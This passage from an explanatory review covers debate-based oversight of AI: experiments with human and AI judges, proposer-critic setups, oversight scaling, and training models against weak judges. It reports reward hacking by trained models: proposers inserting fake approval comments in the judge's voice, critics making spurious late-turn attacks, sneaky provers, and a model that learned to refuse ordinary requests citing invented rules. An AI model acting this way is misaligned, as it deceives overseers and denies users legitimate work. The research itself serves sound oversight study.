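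The share of people who changed their minds gives a fairer comparison. In the debate group, 4 of the 38 people who were right at first switched to the false statement (11%), and 19 of the 54 who were wrong switched to the true one (35%). In the consultancy group, people switched at similar rates whether they were right at first (18 of 41, or 44%) or wrong (16 of 39, or 41%). If the debate group had started at 51.3% accuracy, as the consultancy group did, and switched at the same rates as before, it would have ended at about 63%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16.

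Two more groups read the same kind of debate before a discussion with others. Including them brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%: 58 people corrected a mistake, and 25 switched from a right answer to a wrong one. This estimate is more dependable than the headline result, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. About four in ten readers still chose the falsehood.

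Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy didn't improve. Debate raised it less, from 58 to 68. Filtering by confidence helped somewhat. In the main debate group and the group that later talked to other people, verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. But a developer who kept only these would discard nearly three-quarters of the data, and a quarter of the remaining labels would still be wrong. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% overall.

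Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to related questions. In a separate condition, 89 people read a debate on one question, then answered a different one on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not significantly different from chance. Some of the change could reflect a difference in difficulty between the questions asked before and after the debate. The researchers argue that the final accuracy was almost the same as in the main debate condition, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points. This evidence doesn't settle whether the benefit transfers.

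Another weakness is that no specialist checked the answer key. For example, it lists as true the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a specialist might well dispute.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Debaters | What judges could see | Baseline | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one and two turns | People | Arguments, without having read the whole passage | No arguments | No improvement |
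| Michael and colleagues | People | Arguments and quotations from a hidden passage | Consultancy, 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Arguments and fewer quotations | Consultancy, 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Persuasive AI models | Arguments and verified quotations | Question only, 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | GPT-4o | Arguments that cited web pages, without the pages | Consultancy, about 60% | 70% |
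| Rahman and colleagues, climate | AI models | Arguments | Open consultancy | 3.8 points above the baseline |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments only | Same people before the debate, 41%; consultancy, 49% | 58% |

Human judges did best when the debaters could quote from a passage, probably because neither debater can dispute an exact quotation and a passage usually contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one. A dishonest debater can quote selectively, but the opponent can then quote the next sentence. On the COVID claims, both sides could cite pages the judge couldn't open, including pages that supported the false claims. On Carro and colleagues' questions, a debater could assert almost anything.

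The studies differ in many other ways, including the people, the questions and the quality of the debaters, so the table can't prove that quotations explain the pattern. But two results within single studies support this explanation. Parrish and colleagues' judges improved with extracts but not with arguments, and Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debates between AIs that quoted little. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used AI judges, also found that debate reliably beat answering alone only when there was a hidden text.

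A useful control would give judges the quotations from both sides with the arguments removed. If they did as well as judges who read the full debate, debate would mostly help by making two AIs search a document for relevant evidence. That would still be valuable for a supervisor with a huge code base or a long set of records, where software can confirm that a quotation is real. It would help much less with a question such as whether an experimental result from one model applies to the next, because no document contains the answer.

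Accuracy after debate is a limited measure of how well people resist convincing wrong answers. In every debate, one side argued for the wrong one of two options, so every mistake was a false positive. People accepted the wrong answer in 12% of Khan and colleagues' debates, 16% of Michael and colleagues' human debates, 30% of the COVID debates and 42% of the debates in Carro and colleagues' main condition. The consultancy averages are less informative because they mix honest and dishonest consultants. Michael and colleagues report how often dishonest consultants succeeded, but Carro and colleagues break down their consultancy results only by what people believed beforehand.

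Before the debate, 45 of the 92 people had chosen a false general belief about the topic, for instance that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This group chose the true specific statement 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after it, so most of them still sided with the falsehood that fitted what they already thought. This is the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried about, and it appeared even on subjects where people had no strong reason to care.

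All these rates also depend on the experimenters assigning a debater to argue for the correct answer. If both AIs chose their own answers and picked the same wrong one, the judge would never hear the case against it.

### Juries and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 juries of three by combining verdicts already given by people who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised accuracy to 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest in the human experiments.

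These gains arose because people became more accurate after reading a debate and voting then removed some of their individual errors. Three independent voters who are each right 58.6% of the time would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, and the simple vote did about as well, with 45 of 72 juries correct. Weighting votes by confidence raised that to 47, too small a difference to recommend it over a simple vote.

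Voting did not reliably correct a mistake that most of a jury shared. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time in the half of juries where most members had started with the true general belief, but only 44% of the time in the half where most had started with the false one. Judges with different blind spots would help, but to choose them a developer would have to know in advance which beliefs were relevant to a question.

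Discussing the debate did not help. In one condition, groups of two to four people discussed it for three to ten minutes in a chat room, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models, one assigned to each side. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Between the start of the experiment and the end of the discussion, average confidence rose from 56 to 71 in the human groups and from 63 to 76 in the groups with AI models. A developer who knew only that a group had discussed the debate and felt confident would therefore know very little about whether it was right.

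### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, with much less consistent results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, roughly the level of guessing. Most of the larger models could answer many of the questions correctly before reading anything, so a debate could add little and could still lead them to abandon correct answers.

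To imitate the two groups of people, the researchers also instructed AI judges to start from a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved slightly further toward its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. By contrast, people with false beliefs had moved toward the truth. The comparison is awkward because the researchers told the model both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were good enough, so the model may have just stayed in its role.

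In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that discussed their answers but did not have to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had a wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models, each judge with its own made-up personal background, improved their accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers varied the models and the backgrounds together, so they can't say which of the two helped.

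Khan and colleagues' AI judges had gained 28 points from debate. Carro and colleagues think the results probably differ because debate works best when it gives a judge information it lacks, and less well when the judge has to revise a belief. An AI that hasn't seen a passage can learn from quotations, but one that already has an answer, right or wrong, has to decide whether an opponent's fluent argument is a good enough reason to change it.

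## Do debates help weaker AI judges?

Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. Cost explains much of this difference. Recchia and colleagues paid people $17.50 per question, while a debate about a programming problem in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cost about six cents, not counting the cost of generating the answer being debated. Using AI judges also lets experimenters show a model the same question with and without a debate, or give the same debate to a stronger judge. Developers already use AI models as graders in training, so how well these models judge matters whether or not the results apply to people.

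Tests with weaker AI judges may not reveal much about how well debate would help people, because the two can be weak judges for different reasons. A small model may make arithmetic mistakes, while a person may never have studied the subject. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested both kinds of judge on questions about passages they couldn't see. Debate beat consultancy by 22 percentage points with AI judges (76% against 54%) but by only 10 with people (88% against 78%), so testing only AI judges would have overstated the benefit to people. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, testing only AI judges would have understated it, because debate helped people but mostly didn't help weaker models.

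### Judges that are worse at reasoning

Most earlier experiments with AI judges used QuALITY, where the judge's main handicap is not having read the passage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also wanted judges that were worse at reasoning than the debaters. They used nine sets of two-choice questions. In three, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science and had no hidden text, and the last combined text with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant.

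Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline. Answering alone was harder to beat. When there was a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, although judges that could read the article did better still. Without a hidden text, the effect depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden text |
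|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, a small open model | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn from the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The two judges in between, which are the best stand-ins for a weak supervisor, gained little or nothing. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Asking judges to reason step by step before their verdict tended to make them less accurate, perhaps because they relied less on the debaters' better reasoning.

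A model in training would normally argue for the answer it prefers. To approximate this, Kenton and colleagues kept only the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In open consultancy, judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. Training on such verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. In open debate, where a second model argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices and somewhat more of the right ones. This advantage doesn't show up in average accuracy, which was about equal for the two methods when no text was hidden from the judge and higher for open consultancy when one was.

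The two-choice format helped debate here because, as in the human experiments, it guaranteed that one side argued for the right answer.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and Nakasako tested debates in which both models wrote their own answers to coding and reasoning problems, so both answers could be wrong. Their results from February 2026 were mostly negative. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the answers did at least as well as those who saw a debate. When both answers were wrong, judges tended to endorse one that came with a plausible argument.

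Some of the apparent errors came from a bad answer key. The researchers later audited BigCodeBench, one of their sets of programming tasks, and found problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task was to produce a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test required nine values instead of ten, so a judge that approved a correct program would have been counted as fooled.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Naman Goyal) uses cleaner tasks and a proposer-critic format. The critic agrees or disagrees with the proposer's solution and gives its reasons. After two rounds of further argument, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem and solution. The baseline, open consultancy, has no critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works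 out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

Most of the proposers' solutions were right, so a judge that approved everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore measured macro-F1. For the verdict "wrong", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A judge's F1 score for the verdict "wrong" combines its hits (wrong solutions it rejects), false alarms (correct solutions it rejects) and misses (wrong solutions it approves). Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 score for the verdict "correct". If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 43%, because its F1 score for "wrong" is zero.

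| Task | Debaters | Judge | Macro-F1, consultancy → debate | Wrong solutions approved, as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 76.6% → 90.6% | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5% → 77.3% | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 69.2% → 83.3% | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 77.7% → 79.1% | 13.5% → 13.5% |
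| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 74.1% → 73.9% | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. Where it helped, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. These are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how much less often judges approved wrong programs. Only about 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge approved roughly 61% of those with consultancy and 33% with debate. It rejected about 5% of correct programs in both cases. In the simple model of training from the first table, one round would raise the share of correct programs from 74% to about 81% with the consultancy verdicts and about 89% with the debate verdicts.

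On the puzzles, debate mostly undid the harm that consultancy's one-sided explanations did to Claude Opus 4.5's judgments. False positives made up 16.0% of its verdicts when it saw only the solution, 27.7% when the proposer explained the solution, and 18.5% with debate. Debate still improved on showing the judge only the solution, because the judge approved more correct solutions.

### When the critic helped

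Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions that held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution. It isn't enough for the debaters to be better at checking than at solving, since they were in all five pairings. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge alone, and with the smaller Qwen models it was only 0.7 points better.

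The judge must also check the critic's claims, not just summarize them. Claude Opus reviewed the transcripts and recorded whether judges had done their own checking. In the successful pairings, judges had checked for themselves in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after full debates. For gpt-oss, that share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate.

Two transcripts show the difference. One problem asked for a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below n. A Qwen judge that saw only the program traced it through the examples in the problem statement and approved it. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried a new case with three points and a required total of 3, found that the program's tree had a total of 5, and rejected the program.

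In the other transcript, a program gave the wrong output when the input was 0, and the critic named that input. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table that listed a special rule for 0, which the program did not have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

It is less clear that checking explains the successes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's verdict without checking it. The larger Qwen pairing's judge had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, although the critic's mistakes probably fell on harder questions. The paper's error counts also suggest copying. Copying the critic would have given the right verdict on 89.3% of the programs, while the judge was right on 87.9%. On the puzzles, the judges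 did better than copying by one puzzle with Gemini and three with Claude. These judges had also checked most solutions in consultancy, where they made more mistakes. The critic may have helped by telling them what to check, or by giving them a better verdict to copy.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Both conditions held in the same three pairings, which also had the most capable models, so the data can't separate the effects of the two conditions or rule out general ability as the explanation.

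Elasky and colleagues also reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pairing with a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters. Macro-F1 after debate hardly changed, but after consultancy it rose to 80.5%, which cut debate's lead from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the lead to 7.3 points, which they consider the more robust estimate. With both changes, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. A critic seems most useful to a judge that needs help but is strong enough to use it, which also fits Kenton and colleagues' results.

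### Is this still a debate?

The rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. On the puzzles with Claude, the shorter version cost $0.76 instead of $1.55.

Julian Michael, who led the earlier human study of debate, objected in a comment on the post that this method resembles an elaborate grader more than a debate. A critic that is allowed to agree has no reason to argue against a solution it considers right, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge can detect a skilled liar. The paper also reports that critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong solutions, depending on the pairing, and in those cases the judge heard no argument against the solution.

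Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favor debate, because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split between "correct" and "wrong". Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy had risen by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings.

The June version of the post adds olympiad-style mathematics:

| Debaters and judge | Macro-F1, answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
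|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 64.1% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 75.0% | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 54.1% | 57.5% |

All three judges did worse after the proposer defended its answer than when they saw only the answer. Debate made up for this loss with gpt-oss, but only the larger Qwen pairing did better with debate than with the answer alone. A developer who compared debate only with consultancy would miss that showing the judge just the answer might work equally well.

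These figures also depend on grading only the final answer. In one of the team's pilot debates, the critic accepted an unproved key step in a solution that happened to reach the right number. A judge that rejected this reasoning would have been marked wrong.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Future supervisors may be much further behind the AI than any of these judges were. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what would happen to oversight as that gap grows. They had models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. Besides debate, these were the party game Mafia, a search for malicious code hidden in a program, and a role-play about an AI escaping from a company. Each model received an Elo rating for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is then

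1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

where O is the overseer's rating and S is the rating of the system it oversees. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods, more capable models were better judges of debates but no more persuasive as debaters. This is encouraging because it suggests that stronger debaters don't necessarily make the judge's job harder. But the experiment used models from 2025 and earlier, and researchers had prompted them to debate rather than trained them to win.

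Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate success at a gap of 400 points in general ability, roughly the gap at which users would prefer the stronger model's reply ten times out of eleven. They estimated 51.7% for debate, barely better than chance, and 9.4% to 13.5% for the other games. Debate's lead is mostly due to the scoring, because a judge that tosses a coin is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins as overseer in the other games.

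The estimates already assume that developers use the best number of intermediate overseers, like Burns and colleagues' chain of gradually larger models, and that every step must succeed. Estimated success rates fall further as the gap widens.

### Arguments against a model's own belief

Experimenters usually call a debater dishonest if they assigned it the wrong answer, but the debater may believe that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured models' beliefs first. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and contested issues repeatedly, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then argued for and against their own views before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

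All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them or what the writer believed, it rated arguments against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence.

The advantage in persuasion fits Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may simply have shared the debaters' views. When the two sides argued simultaneously, it chose the same side of a given question an average of 84.5% of the time across different debaters. The questions have no agreed answers, so the study can't establish whether the judge was right. The quality ratings suggest that telling judges to reward the clearer or better-supported argument could favor the side the debater doesn't believe.

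### What the two conditions might mean for a non-expert

Nobody has tested Elasky and colleagues' two conditions on people, so we can only infer how they apply to a human non-expert. The first would often be easy to meet. Someone who can't tell a correct proof from a flawed one will do little better than guess, so a competent critic has a large advantage.

The main difficulty would then be checking the critic's claims. A person can run a program on an input that supposedly breaks it, but the officials with the flood report may be unable to check an objection to its model of river flow. If they always side with the critic, their verdicts will be as accurate as the critic's, and they will approve every wrong claim it missed.

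Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small sample of questions with known answers before relying on debate. When the judges are people, the test should report their accuracy separately for cases where the critic was right and where it was wrong. Researchers could plant false objections and false endorsements to get enough cases where the critic was wrong. People who accept these as readily as genuine ones are not checking the critic. Even good results might not carry over to the questions developers care about most, because questions with known answers are probably easier to check.

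## What happens when models are trained to win over a weak judge?

Most of the debates described so far came from models that had never trained against the judge who read them. Using a judge's verdicts as a reward is riskier, because training reinforces whatever wins the judge's approval. Over thousands of steps, a model can learn to exploit mistakes that the judge makes too rarely for an ordinary test to reveal.

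A judge can do well in a large test and still be a bad source of reward, because training can make a rare trick common. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a model's answers contains a trick that always wins approval, and that the judge approves 60% of the model's other answers. A test on 500 answers has only about a 5% chance of including the trick. In the simple model of training from the first table, each round multiplies the odds of the trick by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The trick appears in 1.6% of answers after 10 rounds, about half after 18, and 97% after 25.

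Tricks that fool a judge may also transfer to new questions more easily than real skill does. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared the rewards models earned on the mathematics problems they were trained on with their rewards on new ones. The gap was much smaller for models trained on a judge's verdicts than for a model trained on correct answers. The researchers suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while different problems need different mathematics.

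### Early experiments

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt in which Radhakrishnan (2023) trained both debaters and judges. The debaters became more convincing and the judges more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to win debates against copies of itself. AI judges became about 4 points more accurate when reading the trained model's debates, but training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

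Both studies used QuALITY questions with two possible answers, and the experimenters assigned the debaters a wrong answer half the time. The results suggest that training models to debate can help a judge choose between two answers. They don't show whether this training would improve a model's own answers, which is what a developer usually wants.

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, asked whether training could make a model's solutions easier to check. They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

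The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which estimated whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, played either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its instructions. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The researchers began each round by training a new verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, including some that provers had written in earlier rounds.

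In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write (soundness). Neural networks can only approximate this, but the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. The helpful prover ended up more accurate than it started, and contractors could judge its solutions about as well as before. It remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that the paper calls a legibility tax.

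Over the rounds, contractors also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This suggests that training against a weak AI judge can produce errors that people miss too, although the result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

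The method needs correct answers to train the verifier and to reward the prover. A developer who has them can reward correctness directly and needs the verifier only to keep solutions readable. The problem is harder when the developer has only the weak judge's verdicts.

### A trick that also fooled stronger judges

A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary user requests, most of which have no single correct answer. The researchers treated the scores of a fairly capable open model, gpt-oss-120B, as the true measure of quality, and trained smaller judges to predict them. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained three small language models, including the 8-billion-parameter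 Llama 3.1, to get high scores from these judges.

With the judges that scored immediately, training followed the pattern from earlier studies of reward models. The small judge's scores rose almost to the maximum, while gpt-oss-120B's eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Neither a penalty for drifting from the starting model nor giving the judge marking criteria written by gpt-oss-120B prevented it.

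The judges that reasoned first gave mixed results:

| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120B on a fixed test (100 is perfect) | What happened to gpt-oss-120B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, scores immediately | 87.8 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasons first, learned only from final scores | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasons first, also learned from gpt-oss-120B's written reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |

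The fixed test did not predict these differences. The judge in the last row agreed with gpt-oss-120B slightly less often than the larger judge in the first row, but it was the only one of the three whose training raised gpt-oss-120B's scores.

But Llama had earned its high scores by learning to refuse ordinary requests, cite invented rules against them and add text that praised the refusal. Scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, as with the rare trick in the example above. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120B's instructions several times to warn it about this behavior, but it still gave the refusals high scores.

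The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which another model, GPT-4.1, compares replies. The trained Llama scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a version trained against a judge that compared pairs of replies scored 86.2% on them. The other two starting models did not do as well.

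Most people would notice at once that a refusal is not the essay they asked for. But a developer who checked training with a stronger AI judge and a separate benchmark could miss the problem, because both gave false reassurance here. The small judge probably learned some of gpt-oss-120B's weaknesses along with its reasoning, which would explain why the same trick worked on both. It doesn't explain why the trick also worked on GPT-4.1.

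### A critic that attacks every answer

Debate training adds a critic, which earns reward when the judge rejects the proposer's answer. This should make it harder for the proposer to win with a trick, but it also rewards the critic for fooling the judge.

A critic learned to fool the judge in an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as concurrent work. They used reinforcement learning to train a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, and with a weak enough judge they improved more than without a critic. But the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then attack it in the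 final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer kept improving even as its judge got worse. The judge's approvals can still improve the proposer as long as it approves correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose that half of the solutions are correct and that the judge at first approves 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts are right 65% of the time. After the critic has trained, the judge approves only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, so its verdicts are right 57.5% of the time. In the simple model of training, one round raises the share of correct solutions from half to 60% with the first set of approval rates and to 80% with the second.

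That model may overrate the second judge. Many reinforcement learning methods respond to the difference between the two approval rates, which has shrunk from 30 points to 15, so the proposer would learn more slowly, though still in the right direction. The harm to its training becomes serious if the critic wins so often that correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward.

### Testing critics without training them

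Reinforcement learning is expensive, and its results depend on many technical settings. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, published a cheaper test by Gould and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers used best-of-n selection as a stand-in for training.

Let J(a, c) be the probability that a weaker judge gives to solution a being correct after reading critique c. A perfect critic would choose the c that makes J as low as possible, and a perfect proposer would choose the solution that does best against it:

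maximize over a: the minimum over c of J(a, c)

The researchers approximated this by letting the proposer choose from up to 20 solutions and the critic from up to 10 critiques. They could strengthen the selection on one side without changing the other, which is hard when one network plays both roles.

One study tested the effects of optimizing for a weak judge's approval on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, choosing programs by the judge's approval raised the proposer's win rate but lowered accuracy. On the puzzles, selecting answers this way raised accuracy by about 20 points, so optimizing for a weak judge's approval isn't always harmful. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programs and proofs. Letting the proposer rebut the critic further improved accuracy on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

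Longer debates use more computing power, which could explain some of these gains. Giving the proposer the same amount of extra thinking worked less well than debate on programs and puzzles, but better on proofs.

Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference to accuracy. The researchers call this result inconclusive because stronger selection made their estimates noisier. According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging one added little except in programming debates with a rebuttal. Using several ordinary critiques might therefore help more than using one very damaging critique.

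The task in one programming example was to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. The proposer's program used a formula that was wrong in general. A weak critique worked through several small cases, wrongly found the formula correct for each, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique used a center point with two neighbors, where the formula gives 6. It claimed that the right number was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

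The right number is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbor and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The program was wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it accepted a false calculation. A critic that can win this way might also persuade the judge that a correct program is wrong.

### Training a proposer and a critic together

The strongest evidence for debate training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in August 2026. The task was to solve mathematics problems similar to those in a difficult American school competition. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge, which did not learn during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing, slightly more than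 the proposer did at first.

The proposer writes a solution, and the critic argues against it. Both can reason privately before they write, but the judge sees only the solution and the critique. The judge gives eight independent verdicts. If six favor the proposer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. In the comparison runs, the judge read the solution without a critique. The researchers used correct answers to measure accuracy, but used them to set rewards in only one run, which served as an upper bound.

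| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The formula for the performance gap recovered, with training against the judge alone as the baseline, gives

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is rough, because the whole gap is under five points and the ceiling comes from one run. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

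The researchers put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training went on, even though reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. A developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than raising the peak by two points.

Debate also kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

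MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct ones that it rejects. Suppose 750 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 700 of these and 100 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its MCC is about 0.58. If it later approves 740 correct solutions and 220 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 77%, but its MCC falls to about 0.24. Like macro-F1, the MCC helps reveal when a judge approves nearly everything.

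Slower training may partly explain why the decline came later with debate, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without a critic, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so at any given step the proposer had been trained less to win over the judge.

### What the models learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments approving its own solution in the voice of the judge or an imaginary opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank over training from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

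In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, numbered in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer answered 2⁷ = 128, reasoning that any of the first seven letters might remain and that letter 9 would always come first. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, and adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives the correct answer, 704.

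The proposer's solution included made-up statements of approval from the opponent and the judge, and the real judge accepted the answer of 128. The judge had evidently not followed the argument, because its evaluation placed letter 9 last, while the solution had placed it first.

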